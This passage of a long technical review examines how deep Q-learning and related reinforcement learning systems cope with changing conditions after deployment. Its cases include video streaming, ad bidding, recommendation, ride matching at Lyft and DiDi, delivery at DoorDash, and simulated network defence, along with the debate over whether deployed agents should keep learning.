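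They blame the choice of training data. Most viewing sessions are alike, so a random sample contains few of the rare ones in which videos stall. Their system, Memento, estimates how common each kind of example is in its collection and discards mostly the common ones. It retrains only when the remaining collection covers noticeably more situations than before. Over nine months on Puffer, Memento retrained seven times and stalled 14 percent less than the network that was never retrained, but its picture quality was 0.13 percent lower.

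If the same connection conditions had begun to produce different arrival times, keeping rare old examples, as Memento does, should have made predictions worse. Memento's success suggests that Puffer's changes were mostly virtual drift, in which the mix of conditions changes but the arrival times in old examples remain valid.

Fugu also had advantages that the proxy's agent lacked. Its inputs included detailed measurements of each connection, which showed when a network was slow, just as the inputs to Loon's controller included the wind. It received the true arrival time of every piece within seconds and never had to try bad actions deliberately. A poor choice for one viewer had little effect on the next, whereas a poor timeout at the proxy lengthens the queues for all later requests. Even so, Yan and colleagues could not rule out that a viewer on an unfamiliar kind of network would make Fugu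 fail badly before its next retraining.

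## Advertising auctions and online recommendation

Bids in an advertising auction affect one another far more than Fugu's choices of video quality do, because a higher bid for one ad pushes others down the page and competing advertisers can respond. In 2018, three research teams published systems that used deep Q-learning with real customers. One chose bids in the search auctions of Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, one made recommendations on Alibaba's shopping site Taobao, and one picked articles for a news app.

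### Bidding hour by hour

When a shopper types "running shoes" into Alibaba's search box, the platform finds the ads with matching keywords, ranks them by relevance score multiplied by bid, and shows the highest-ranked ads. Advertisers normally set a fixed bid for each keyword. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sponsored Search Real-time Bidding* (2018), Zhao, Qiu and colleagues trained DQN to vary the bids during the day to get as many sales as possible from each ad for the same spending.

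An obvious design treats each auction as a step and the bid as the action. Zhao and colleagues trained an existing method of this kind on auctions from one day in late December 2017 and tested it in simulation on auctions from another day. They compared it with their own method, which makes one decision per hour. The table shows the change in sales per yuan spent on advertising, relative to fixed keyword bids and averaged over ten ads.

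| Decisions made | Training day | Other day |
|---|---|---|
| Auction by auction | +250% | −10% |
| Hour by hour | +120% | +99% |

These published averages differ from the plain means of the ten ads, which for the other day are −16 percent for the auction-level policy and +115 percent for the hourly policy. Either way, the hourly policy did better that day. It beat fixed bids for all ten ads, while the auction-level policy did worse than fixed bids for seven.

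Zhao and colleagues attribute the failure to a changing environment, since the number of auctions and the behaviour of users differ from day to day. Much of the daily variation was probably noise. If an ad averages 400 clicks an hour, random variation moves the hourly count by about 20, or 5 percent. In a single second it averages 0.11 clicks, so it usually gets none and occasionally gets one, and the exact sequence will never recur even if the shoppers haven't changed. Learning one day's sequence therefore doesn't help a policy the next day. Zhao and colleagues themselves describe the result as serious overfitting.

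Their hourly state contains the remaining budget, the hour, and totals and rates for that hour, such as clicks, costs and the share of clicks that led to a purchase. These figures follow a similar daily pattern, with few auctions between three and seven in the morning, strong competition at about nine and many purchases at about eight in the evening. Including the hour in the state gives each period its own payoffs, as it did for the van.

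A single bid for a whole hour would waste what the platform knows about each search. The network therefore doesn't set bids directly. Once an hour it picks one of 100 values for a multiplier α, and the system then calculates each bid as

bid = α · predicted conversion rate

where the conversion rate is the probability that a click leads to a purchase. If α is 200 yuan, a search with a predicted rate of 2 percent gets a bid of 4 yuan, and one with 1 percent gets 2 yuan. A separate model makes these predictions, so bids can follow changes in who is searching even while α stays the same.

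Zhao and colleagues give little evidence for their claim that hourly patterns are stable. They observed that, for a given action and a given current value of a statistic, the statistic's value in the next hour stayed within 3 percent of its average. They then treated all values in that range as identical, using a rule that ignored differences of up to 10 percent. But they looked at adjacent days, such as Sunday 28 and Monday 29 January 2018, which cannot show whether the same pattern holds in June.

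All trial and error took place in a simulator because random bids on the live platform would have cost advertisers too much. The simulator replayed recorded auctions with different bids and used predictions for purchases that had never happened. The researchers' computers could process its 200 billion simulated auctions in two hours, fast enough to train a new policy every night. In the live test, the networks had trained on auctions collected a day earlier.

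Live gains were smaller. For the same ten ads, sales per yuan rose by 35 percent on average, and nine of the ten improved. In a test on 1,000 ads on 5 February 2018, the gain was only 6 percent. The ten ads had no keywords in common, while many of the 1,000 competed with one another. Giving each ad's network a share in the total reward of all the ads, in addition to its own reward, raised the gain to 13 percent. So a bidding policy can look better in a small trial than it will once many advertisers use it, because wider use changes the auction. Replaying old auctions can't reveal this effect because the rivals' bids are fixed.

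### When the mix of customers changes

Suppose that a recommendation leads to a purchase in 2 percent of visits by students and 6 percent of visits by parents. If half the visitors are students in the morning, 4 percent of visits end in a purchase. If only a quarter are students in the evening, the figure rises to 5 percent. Neither group has changed its behaviour and the policy is the same, but a program that is given only the overall purchase rate would attribute the 25 percent increase to its latest actions, and would make the same mistake when the rate falls the next morning.

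*Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Environment with Application to Online Recommendation* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2018) introduces Robust DQN, a method for dealing with drifting payoffs on Taobao. It changes how DQN samples its replay buffer and calculates rewards.

Ordinary DQN samples the buffer at random, so a rush of parents soon fills the training batches with parents. Robust DQN uses *stratified* sampling, which divides the stored transitions into groups and draws a set number from each. According to *A Survey on Deep Reinforcement Learning for Data Processing and Analytics* (2021), Robust DQN groups customers by traits that change slowly, such as age and gender, and samples more from groups whose rewards vary more. In statistics, the usual rule makes the number of samples proportional to a group's share times the standard deviation of its results. With equal numbers of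 students and parents, the standard deviations are about 0.14 and 0.24, so a batch of 100 would contain 37 students and 63 parents, and each group's average would then count for half.

Sampling past data by visitor group corrects for a change in who visits the site, but it doesn't help when everyone starts to buy more, as during a big discount. It also lets the program fill each group with older data, which is risky if the group's tastes have changed.

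### Subtracting a benchmark group's result

To correct for changes that affect everyone, Robust DQN sets aside some customers as a benchmark group and serves them with a model trained beforehand on old data. The program subtracts that group's current average reward from the reward it receives itself:

corrected reward = reward − benchmark group's average reward

*Optimized Recommender Systems with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that Chen and colleagues call this the approximate regretted reward. Nobody can calculate true regret on a live site because the best action is unknown, so they use the benchmark model as a substitute.

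In a hypothetical example, a page can recommend either bestsellers or clearance stock, and every visitor spends twice as much during a sale. The figures are average sales per visit in yuan.

| | Ordinary day | Sale day |
|---|---|---|
| Bestsellers | 5 | 10 |
| Clearance stock | 4 | 8 |
| Benchmark group | 4.5 | 9 |

Bestsellers earn more than clearance stock both on ordinary days and during the sale. But suppose the program learned the value of bestsellers on ordinary days and first tries clearance stock during the sale. It records 5 for bestsellers and 8 for clearance stock, so it recommends clearance stock. This loses 2 yuan per visit until the sale ends, then 1 yuan per visit until the estimate for clearance stock comes down, which could take a long time with a large replay buffer. After the correction, bestsellers score 5 − 4.5 = +0.5 and clearance stock scores 8 − 9 = −1, so the program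 keeps recommending bestsellers.

Subtracting the benchmark works perfectly only if the sale adds the same amount to every option's payoff, but here the sale doubles every payoff. A third option worth 4.8 yuan on an ordinary day and 9.6 in the sale would score +0.6 if tried during the sale. It would appear to beat bestsellers, although it is worse on both days. Dividing by the benchmark would rank the two correctly in this case, giving bestsellers 1.11 and the third option 1.07.

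The benchmark also needs many customers. Most visits end without a purchase and a few end with a large one, so the standard deviation per visit might be 50 yuan. An average over 10,000 visits then has a standard error of 0.5 yuan, which is as large as the bestsellers' lead over the benchmark. A million visits would reduce the standard error to 0.05 yuan.

Over months, the benchmark can go out of date. If its model keeps suggesting products that fewer people want and its average falls from 4.5 to 4, the corrected reward for bestsellers rises from 0.5 to 1 even though bestsellers perform no better. This distorts comparisons between actions last tried in different seasons, but not between actions tried on the same day.

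### News that lasts four hours

*DRN* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) studied a news app whose readers stopped clicking on an article an average of 4.1 hours after publication. A network with a separate output for each article would be out of date within hours. DRN instead predicts a Q-value from an article's features, including its topic, its provider and how many clicks it got in the past hour and the past day, so it can rate an article that nobody has read yet. The steady arrival of new articles is then mostly virtual drift, a change in the inputs rather than in how they relate to payoffs.

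Readers' interests also change, and the recommendations themselves may change them. Zheng and colleagues show one reader whose interests shifted from politics towards entertainment and technology over ten weeks. DRN follows such changes by training every 60 minutes on a sample of recent clicks from its replay buffer. Its discount factor is only 0.4, so a reward two steps ahead counts for 16 percent of its value, and old estimates of future reward cause only a short lag.

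Every 30 minutes, DRN also makes a small adjustment based on its exploration. It copies the current network and changes each weight at random by up to 10 percent. Both networks rank the available articles, and the app shows readers a list that mixes the two rankings. DRN moves the current weights a small step towards the altered ones only if the altered network's articles do better.

Exploring with a slightly altered network is less disruptive than epsilon-greedy exploration, which might show a basketball fan an article on mortgage rates. The altered network mostly swaps articles that were already close in the ranking. But a topic with a very low rating seldom gets a trial, so DRN could miss a reader's new interest for much the same reason that a program misses the improved lever.

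Zheng and colleagues ran DRN and nine other methods in the app for a month and divided 64,610 users evenly among them. The table gives a selection.

| Method | Clicks per 100 recommended articles |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.59 |
| HLinUCB, a bandit method and the best of the outside methods | 0.85 |
| DRN's network, immediate reward only | 1.00 |
| With future reward | 1.11 |
| With future reward and a bonus for return visits | 0.89 |
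| The same, with epsilon-greedy exploration | 0.83 |
| The same, with cautious exploration (full DRN) | 1.13 |

The full DRN system got 36 percent more clicks than the version with epsilon-greedy exploration, but only 2 percent more than the version with future reward alone, and Zheng and colleagues give no margins of error. The bonus for return visits seems to have reduced clicks, and cautious exploration made up for the loss. Readers using the full system also clicked on the most varied articles.

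The experiment does not measure the value of frequent updates, because the outside methods also kept updating during the test and no group had a frozen network. The test also lasted a month, less than half the time over which the reader in the example changed interests.

### Later systems

Networks with one output per action have trouble when the catalogue changes. In *The Adaptive Q-Network for Recommendation Tasks with Dynamic Item Space*, Zhu, Lai and colleagues describe standard reinforcement learning as ineffective when the set of items is not fixed, and propose a Q-network for that case. The method in *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments* improved on the best earlier replay methods by 11.54 percent in tests on four benchmarks rather than on customers.

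Since 2018, several commercial systems have done most or all of their learning away from live customers. *Virtual-Taobao* (2018) describes an early example, a simulator of Taobao's shoppers built from about 400 million records. The researchers collected these records by showing some real shoppers search results ranked by a random policy, so the data include actions that a trained policy would neglect. But the simulated shoppers always behave as the real ones did when the data were recorded, so a program trained on them never encounters new habits.

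The most relevant recent example is *Session-Level Dynamic Ad Load Optimization using Offline Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta. Liu and colleagues trained DQN entirely on recorded data to decide how many ads, and which types, to show during a visit. Such data can be misleading. For example, if the old system showed more ads to its keenest users, the data might suggest that ads make people stay longer. Because the distribution of the data also changes, they also developed a robust version, designed to work well when conditions differ from those in the training data. Meta deployed the system, which did better than earlier methods in offline and live tests.

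Deep Q-learning is therefore still used commercially, with training done offline. A robust policy has a safety margin that helps if behaviour shifts a little and then settles. If behaviour keeps shifting in the same direction, it eventually exceeds that margin and somebody has to retrain the network.

Alibaba's bidding research has replaced reinforcement learning in one system, AIGB, with a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators. The model produces a whole sequence of bidding decisions, according to the technology site BestHub. In Alibaba's live tests, AIGB led to more purchases, higher total sales and a better return on spending than reinforcement learning. AIGB has no Q-values to go out of date, but it still learns from past auctions, so its bids could also get worse when competitors change their strategy.

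### What a two-week test can show

A live test usually assigns customers at random to a new policy or an old one and runs both at once. The old policy's group serves the same purpose as Robust DQN's benchmark, because a holiday or a heatwave affects both groups. In *BCRLSP* (2022), a Taobao app spent a week testing different policies for setting the cash bonuses it paid users for checking in. The company raised the budget during the test, and both costs and the share of users who came back rose above the offline results. Someone comparing these results only with earlier figures would have attributed both increases to the new policy. But compared with the existing expert policy over the same week, the new policy raised the share of users who came back by only 0.53 percent.

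Even a fair live test measures a model's performance only on the days it runs. A click-prediction model described in *Collaborative Contrastive Network for Click-Through Rate Prediction* (2024) raised orders per user by 12.7 percent in a live test during Double 11, a big shopping festival on Taobao, while two rival models did worse than the existing one. The developers ran another test at a different time against a different model, and theirs won again. This is good evidence that the gain did not depend on the festival, but it doesn't show how long the gain will last.

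*Sequential Search with Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports daily results from three two-week live tests of a shopping search engine. The new ranking methods were ahead on all but one day. In offline tests, the reinforcement learning version improved the ranking less than half as much for users searching in a category new to them as for users searching in a familiar one. This suggests that its advantage could shrink if many customers changed what they shop for, although the daily gains in the live tests showed no sign of declining.

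A short test would probably miss such a decline. Suppose a new policy starts 5 percent ahead of the old one and loses 1 percentage point of its lead each month as customers change. After five months the lead is gone, but in two weeks it falls by only half a point. If random variation moves each day's measured lead by about 1 point, independently of other days, a straight line fitted to n days of results has a slope with a standard error of

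1 / √( n(n² − 1) / 12 ) points per day

In a 14-day test, the uncertainty in the estimated trend is about 2 points a month, twice the decline itself. A 12-week test is six times as long and reduces the uncertainty about 15-fold, to 0.14 points a month, so the decline would be unmistakable. However, a longer test must also account for seasonal swings in the lead.

A shrinking lead could also mean that the old policy had been retrained and improved. To measure drift, an operator has to keep a few customers on a frozen copy of the new policy for months while the main version continues to learn, much as Puffer's researchers did with their prediction networks. Bidding is harder to test this way because the frozen and updated policies compete in the same auctions and affect each other's results. Ride matching has a similar problem, since two policies in one city draw on the same drivers.

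## Ride matching at Lyft and whether deployed agents should keep learning

Since 2021, the ride-hailing company Lyft has matched riders to drivers with a program that learns while it runs. In *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023) explain that the project began in early 2020, when the pandemic disrupted demand and the supply of drivers and showed that Lyft's algorithms adapted poorly to shocks.

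Sending the nearest free driver to each rider works badly when drivers are scarce. The nearest driver is often far away, so drivers spend more time reaching riders and serve fewer of them, which makes free drivers even scarcer. The rule also ignores where each trip will leave the driver.

### What a driver's position is worth

Lyft's program estimates how much a driver at a given place and time will earn over the next few hours. In an example from Azagirre and colleagues, two drivers start in Oakland at 7 am. One earns $300 and the other, who stops early, earns $150, so the position is worth $225. After each match, the program corrects its estimate V for the driver's starting position s:

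V(s) ← V(s) + α · [ r + γᵈ · V(s′) − V(s) ]

Here r is the fare, s′ is the destination and d is the length of the trip. The program treats an idle driver as making a four-second trip with no fare, which slightly lowers the value of the driver's position.

Every few seconds, the program gathers the waiting requests and the free drivers. It gives each possible pair a weight and finds the set of pairs with the highest total. The weight is

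r + (1 − p) · (γᵈ · V(s′) − V(s))

where r is now the expected fare and p is the probability that the trip will be cancelled.

Suppose a driver's current position is worth $30. One rider would pay $20 to go to a suburb worth $15, and another would pay $14 to go to the airport, which is worth $32. Ignoring cancellations and discounting, the suburban trip has a weight of 20 + 15 − 30 = 5 and the airport trip has a weight of 14 + 32 − 30 = 16. The program ranks the airport trip higher despite its lower fare.

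If the program sends many drivers to the airport, they have to wait for passengers and each earns less. The updates for idle drivers then lower the airport's value. Once it falls to $18, the trip there has a weight of only 2, and the suburb becomes the better choice. The program's own assignments have changed the payoffs of later ones, even though riders want the same trips as before. With frozen values, the program would keep sending drivers to the crowded airport.

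The values also change with outside events. During one week in Miami, they matched the previous week's at first, rose on New Year's Eve as demand grew and drivers became scarce, and returned to the earlier pattern in the last two days.

### How the method differs from DQN

DQN learns a Q-value for every action, which would be impractical for ride matching because ten drivers and ten riders can be paired in more than 3.6 million ways. Lyft's program learns only the value of positions, and a conventional optimiser chooses the pairs. The program learns on-policy from current matches, so it doesn't need DQN's replay buffer, which would hold old fares, or its target network, which would delay updates.

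The program also does not use a neural network. It calculates a position's value as a weighted sum of numbers for map squares, times of day and vehicle types, giving more weight to nearby squares. Azagirre and colleagues considered deep learning too opaque for such a critical system. Lyft's success is therefore evidence for learning from live rewards, but not for deep Q-learning.

Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild*, describe a similar system at DiDi, a Chinese ride-hailing company. It matches drivers every two seconds and updates its values every ten. In simulations based on three days of real data, they compared this system, and an earlier one that also learned while running, with a deep network that was trained on past trips and was not updated afterwards. The table gives the gain in drivers' income over matching by pickup distance alone.

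| Method | City I | City II | City III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen deep network | 2.94% | 1.53% | 3.11% |
| Earlier live learner | 4.02% | 1.96% | 2.88% |
| New live learner | 4.28% | 1.36% | 4.20% |

Each live learner did worse than the frozen network in City II, where riders cancelled most often. Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues explain that live learners have seen few trips early in the day, so they can make many matches that riders cancel. The frozen network had used far more data to learn where cancellations were likely. The new learner also differed from the network in other ways, such as how it weighted fares, so its lead in the other two cities doesn't come from live learning alone.

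### Switchback tests

Lyft compared the new policy with the old one using *switchback tests*, which alternate two policies over time for everyone in a region. If the two policies ran side by side, better driver positioning under the new policy would also help the old policy's riders, and the test would understate the benefit.

In the basic design, a random draw decides whether the new or the old policy runs in one period, and the other policy runs in the next. The assignments are reversed a week later, so each policy covers both Monday morning and Saturday night. This prevents daily and weekly patterns in demand from favouring either policy.

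The periods have to be long because the new policy can move drivers only by giving them trips. At Lyft, most measures took two to three hours to settle after a switch. Suppose better positioning adds 3 percent to completed rides, and this gain builds up steadily over three hours and fades at the same rate under the old policy. If the policies alternate every hour, the gain rises and falls between the same two levels, so its average is the same under both policies and the test shows no difference. If the periods last six hours and the first three hours of each are discarded, the test shows the full 3 percent. Azagirre and colleagues concluded that they needed periods of more than four hours, and they discarded the data around each switch.

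They ran the tests for a month across all of Lyft's regions. The share of requests for which Lyft could find no driver fell by 13 percent, and rider cancellations fell by 3 percent. Five-star ratings rose by 1 percent. Using internal models, Lyft estimated the benefit at millions of additional rides and more than $30 million in revenue a year. Azagirre and colleagues say waiting times also became shorter, but give no figure.

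DiDi's gains were smaller. In a two-week test that alternated matching methods every three hours in five cities, drivers' income rose by 1.3 percent on average but fell by 0.7 percent in one of the two smallest cities. If DiDi's markets settle as slowly as Lyft's, three hours is too short to measure the full effect.

Lyft's old policy ignored drivers' future earnings. The test therefore measured the combined benefit of looking ahead and learning live, so it can't show how much of the $30 million Lyft would have earned with frozen value estimates.

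### The argument for never stopping

Behdin and colleagues use Lyft as a leading example in their argument against freezing policies at deployment. They concede that some programs can stop learning, such as a checkers program that has solved the game. Their argument concerns what they call *measurable deployment*, in which an agent still receives a usable reward but can't reach an optimal policy with its limited memory, computing power and time. They argue that the best agent in this position never stops learning, because no policy it can reach is best in every situation it will meet.

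They name four sources of change after deployment:

- The agent's own actions change its environment, as Lyft's assignments do when they move drivers.
- Outside forces such as seasons, new regulations and ageing hardware change the dynamics.
- The people responsible for the agent change its goals, for example by adding a safety constraint to the reward.
- The agent meets situations that never arose in training.

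The first three can all cause payoff drift. The fourth may be only virtual drift, but a frozen policy can't correct its mistakes in new situations either.

The argument also requires that further learning help the agent more than it harms it. In an unchanging world, a small network may have a best available set of weights even if it can't represent the optimal policy. Learning with a constant step size then keeps adding noise to its estimates, as it did with the levers. Behdin and colleagues cite earlier research in which tracking beat convergence even in a fixed environment, because the agent's observations left out part of the state. Continued learning can therefore help without drift, though this result doesn't show that it always will.

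### The Rusting Pendulum

To test their view, Behdin and colleagues simulated a pendulum whose joint slowly rusts. The agent applies torque to swing the pendulum upright and keep it there. It observes the pendulum's position and speed but not the rust, which adds a braking force of −b times the speed. The coefficient b grows roughly with the square of time, so about three quarters of the increase comes in the second half of the run.

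The agent learned with Sarsa(λ), an on-policy relative of Q-learning. Sarsa's training target uses the value of the action the agent will take next, whereas Q-learning uses the highest value available. With λ set to 0.95, each correction also adjusts the estimates for recent steps. The agent chose among seven levels of torque and kept a constant step size of 0.1. Each run lasted 250,000 steps with no resets. Every 30,000 steps, the researchers copied the current policy and ran the copy without further learning.

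The frozen copies did as well as the converged learner on an ordinary pendulum. On the rusting one, their performance declined because they had never learned the stronger torques it now required, while the learner stayed close to optimal. This pattern held across 30 runs, though Behdin and colleagues published the results only as curves, without a table of scores.

The experiment shows that a frozen policy can fail under hidden, one-way drift. It is less informative about deep Q-learning, because the agent used a linear function of fixed features and had no replay buffer. On the weakening car, DQN did badly even though it kept learning. The experiment also did not test a policy trained in advance on many levels of rust, which might have coped without learning further.

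### Testing a policy before release

Engineers can test a frozen policy at length, list its failures and set bounds on its performance before anyone depends on it. Behdin and colleagues reply that these bounds stop holding as the world changes. The policy then becomes unsafe or requires human intervention, which carries its own risks. They advise operators to keep monitoring the agent and to have a fallback policy ready.

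This reply weakens the case for frozen policies, but testing a learning policy still gives less assurance than testing a frozen one. A learner tested in March may behave differently in April even if its environment hasn't changed.

Policies that keep learning after deployment also make other teams' experiments harder to interpret. Sébastien Martin, who worked on Lyft's system, gives an example in Kellogg Insight's *At Their Best, Self-Learning Algorithms Can Be a "Win-Win-Win"* (2023). If the pricing team runs an experiment while the matching program is changing itself, the team can't easily tell whether a result came from the experiment or from the change in matching.

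Restricting what the learned policy controls is a partial solution. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning from Delayed Marketplace Feedback for Objective-Weight Adaptation* (Wu, Hou and Xie, 2026) describes a system at the food-delivery company DoorDash, where a conventional optimiser assigns orders to couriers. A policy trained offline with Double DQN only adjusts how much weight the optimiser gives to speed, by choosing one of five multipliers from 0.8 to 1.2 for each restaurant or shop. Engineers can test all five in advance, so a badly wrong Q-value can do only limited harm.

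The gains were small too. In a two-week switchback test, the share of orders that couriers delivered in batches rose by 0.5 percentage points, and couriers waited about 0.9 seconds less at pickup. Delivery times did not change significantly. DoorDash's policy doesn't learn after deployment, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that its reliability depends heavily on stable market dynamics.

### Retraining at intervals

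A company can also freeze a policy and replace it regularly. Uber's *Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Marketplace Balance* describes a value network, similar to DQN, that the company trains offline on completed trips and idle time. Uber retrains it every week and uses it in more than 400 cities. If the network's predictions get worse, the matching system automatically relies on them less. In switchback tests, drivers' earnings rose by 0.52 percent and riders' cancellations fell by 2.2 percent.

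Behdin and colleagues object that in most retraining, people decide when and how the policy changes, and they may choose badly. But they accept retraining as continual learning if the agent itself triggers it. One of their success stories is Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers and gets a new model every 1.5 to 2 hours, trained on users' latest responses. This is very frequent retraining, so much of the disagreement is about how often to retrain.

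The right retraining interval depends on how fast payoffs move. Suppose a policy loses 0.1 percent of its value for each day since its last training. The average loss is then 0.35 percent with weekly retraining and 0.05 percent with daily retraining, a difference that may not justify the extra work. On Puffer, the video service, researchers could detect no benefit from daily retraining. But the surge in Miami began and ended within a week, so a network retrained weekly would have missed it unless its inputs reflected the shortage of drivers.

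Constant updating can even be harmful. In *Pausing Policy Learning in Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Jin and colleagues (2024) studied an agent that forecasts future Q-values, updates its policy for a while and then holds it fixed. They proved a tighter upper limit on regret with pauses than without. A tighter limit doesn't prove lower regret, but pauses also gave higher rewards in three changing test environments. These results contradict the idea that more frequent updates are always better, but they still support Behdin and colleagues' broad position because the agent resumes learning after each pause.

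### Late and corrupted rewards

Learning during deployment is difficult when rewards arrive late or are hard to attribute to particular actions. At DoorDash, the average delivery takes about 33 minutes and the policy makes a new choice every 20 seconds, so it makes almost 100 further choices before it receives the outcome of an order. The reward is also an average for the whole region, which makes it hard to tell which shop's multiplier helped. Uber names delayed feedback as a key challenge too, because the effects of a match can take hours to appear.

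Corrupted rewards are a worse problem for an agent that keeps learning. If a software fault recorded every fare from one district as zero for an hour, a live learner would lower the district's value and send drivers elsewhere, while a frozen policy would not change. DiDi's program averages recent fares in each area before learning from them, which gives it some protection against misleading prices. The averaging keeps a brief promotion from distorting the values, but it also delays the response to a lasting change in prices.

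Behdin and colleagues reply that agents can sometimes learn from changes in estimated value before a late reward arrives, or train a model to fill in missing rewards. They concede the point about untrustworthy rewards and limit their argument to reliable signals. This is a large concession, since an operator may not discover that a reward was wrong until the agent has learned from it.

### The cost of exploration

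An agent that keeps learning may also have to keep trying actions that look bad. Trying such actions on the server proxy produced queues that grew without limit. Behdin and colleagues cite research on safe exploration and on agents that act cautiously in unfamiliar situations, but they don't show that these methods would work in a large commercial system.

DoorDash limited the harm by choosing multipliers at random in only 0.5 percent of its regions, about 20 out of 4,000, and picking new regions every two hours. After two days, it trained a first policy, then collected two more days of data with half of the choices still random. This is a sensible way to explore when a poor choice delays a few meals. But the exploration then ended, so DoorDash could miss a multiplier that later improves.

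Lyft probably needs less deliberate exploration because riders' requests already take drivers all over the city. Its rewards also arrive quickly, and a poor match usually wastes a few minutes. These conditions make a convincing case for continued learning. The case is much weaker where a single experiment could cause a rare, severe loss. Loon's controller, which could observe the changing wind, also did well without continued learning.

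### Adapting without changing the weights

Run and Ding survey *in-context reinforcement learning*, which lets an agent adapt while its weights stay frozen. The policy takes the form

π(a | o, C), with fixed weights

where o is the current observation and C is the context, a record that may include recent actions, rewards and stored examples. During training, the model meets many tasks and learns to infer from the context which rules apply. In one version, called algorithm distillation, it trains on the histories of another learning program and picks up how that program improved with experience.

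A longer context usually helps in a fixed task, but after a reward change, examples that were once good can mislead the model. When the left lever's reward flipped from +1 to −1, DQN's replay buffer delayed the switch by 500,000 pulls. A model that averages a context of 200 pulls would need only 100 to switch, and one trained on changing tasks could learn to give recent rewards more weight. But discarding the early examples is also risky, because the old rewards may return.

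Choosing examples from a larger memory can make the problem worse. If the system selects the past episodes with the highest rewards, it will favour those from before the rewards fell. Run and Ding therefore recommend testing how quickly agents recover after a change, whether they reject outdated examples, and whether they can reuse old ones when earlier conditions return.

In-context learning only partly restores the advantage of testing in advance. The weights stay the same, but the agent's behaviour depends on its context, and engineers can't test every context it might meet. A corrupted reward in the context can also mislead the agent, although the effect ends once that reward is no longer there.

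Behdin and colleagues accept that adapting through context could count as continual learning, but consider it an open question whether a finite context can support enough exploration or show which past actions led to a reward. The mushroom-collecting DQN had a very simple form of context, an average of its recent rewards, and still needed to keep learning.

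## Network defence and failures that give no warning

Continued learning is less practical for a program that defends a computer network than it is at Lyft, where rewards come quickly and mistakes do little harm. An intrusion can stay hidden for weeks, and a single one can be ruinous. Attackers also change their methods when the old ones stop working, and any software update can change the payoff of a given response.

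### Defenders trained against one attacker

In their systematic review *SoK*, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) checked 66 papers from 2018 to 2025 that applied deep reinforcement learning to cybersecurity for 11 methodological mistakes, and found at least two in every paper. One of the mistakes is ignoring changing conditions. Of the 66 papers, 23 failed to deal with such changes, 13 dealt with some of them, and the other 30 "did not have, or adequately handled" them. Because that last group includes studies of tasks without any drift, at most 30 papers adequately handled changing conditions, and possibly far fewer.

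Two reviewers judged each paper and settled ambiguous cases in the paper's favour, so 23 is probably an undercount. However, the review left out work in which several agents learn at once, where one would expect to find attackers that adapt. Only seven of the 66 papers were about autonomous network defence.

The most common omission was the behaviour of other actors, for example when a study assumed a fixed attacker. McFadden and colleagues demonstrated the harm this does in MiniCAGE, a simulated company network with 13 machines. The defender loses 0.1 points for each office computer under an attacker's control, 1 point each time it restores a machine, and 10 points each time the attacker disrupts the critical server. One simulated attacker, B-line, heads straight for that server. Another, Meander, tries to take over the whole network on the way. The table gives the average scores of defenders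 trained with PPO. The best possible score is zero.

| Attacker in training | Score against B-line | Score against Meander | Score against a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-line | −19.0 | −104.1 | −61.4 |
| Meander | −79.0 | −61.0 | −70.2 |
| Mixture | −40.2 | −79.2 | −60.2 |

A defender trained only against B-line lost more than five times as much against Meander as against B-line, scoring −104.1. About half of the extra loss arose because Meander is a harder opponent, since even the defender trained against it scored −61.0. The other 43 points were lost by training against the wrong attacker. Training against both attackers improved the worst score from −104.1 to −79.2, but against the mixture the resulting defender did hardly any better than the one trained only against B-line.

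The order of moves mattered almost as much. A defender trained to move before the attacker scored −17.2 in that order and −72.7 when the attacker moved first. A defender trained with the attacker moving first lost much less when the order changed, falling from −15.8 to −21.0. A software update that delayed the defender's alerts by one step could therefore weaken the defence even if the attackers did nothing new.

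These experiments changed the attacker or the order of moves all at once, and the defenders did not learn afterwards. They show how much an outdated policy can lose, but not how a gradual change would unfold. McFadden and colleagues warn that software and firewall updates can slowly degrade an agent and cause "silent failures".

### A rare loss becomes less rare

Suppose a defender can leave a slightly suspicious connection open. This usually earns +1, because an employee can keep working, but it costs 1,000 if the connection belongs to an intruder. If that happens with probability p, the average reward is

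(1 − p) · 1 − p · 1,000 = 1 − 1,001p

Leaving the connection open is worthwhile as long as p is below about 0.001. The table shows what happens as p rises above that. The last column counts each loss as only −1, as DQN's reward clipping would.

| Probability of a loss, p | True average reward | Chance of 300 uses without a loss | Average clipped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | +0.90 | 97% | 0.9998 |
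| 0.001 | 0.00 | 74% | 0.998 |
| 0.002 | −1.00 | 55% | 0.996 |

At the highest rate, the action does as much harm on average as it once seemed to do good, yet in more than half of all runs of 300 uses, every use will earn +1. Such a run is therefore weak evidence that the action is safe. To be 95 percent confident that p is below the break-even point, the program would need about 3,000 uses without a loss. If p were 0.002, that many uses would produce six losses on average, totalling 6,000 points.

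Changing the step size does not solve the problem. This example assumes that blocking a connection is worth 0 and that only the immediate reward counts. With a step size of 0.01, one loss moves the Q-value of leaving a connection open from about 1 to −9, and the program stops leaving connections open. It would do the same after the first loss at p = 0.0001, when leaving them open was still the better choice. A step size of 0.0001 averages out single losses, but after p jumps from 0.0001 to 0.002, the program must leave connections open about 6,400 times before the average Q-value falls below zero. By then it will have suffered about 13 losses of 1,000 each.

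With clipped rewards, the program never switches, because the average clipped reward stays positive until p exceeds one half. At that point, the true average is about −500. In MiniCAGE, clipping individual rewards would make an attack on the critical server count no more than restoring one machine.

Distributional learning can miss the loss even without clipping. Suppose QR-DQN, the method behind Loon's balloon controller, uses 200 evenly spaced quantiles, the lowest of which is the 0.25th percentile of outcomes. A loss with a probability of 0.2 percent falls below that percentile, so all 200 quantiles and their average can equal +1.

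Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *A Black Swan Hypothesis*, analyse agents that treat a rare event as impossible and also underestimate how much harm it does. They prove that more experience does not necessarily correct such an agent. Its estimates converge to the correct values for the world as it perceives it, but under certain conditions those values always differ from the true ones by at least a fixed amount. Clipping has a similar effect, since a million more uses at p = 0.002 would only bring the estimate closer to 0.996.

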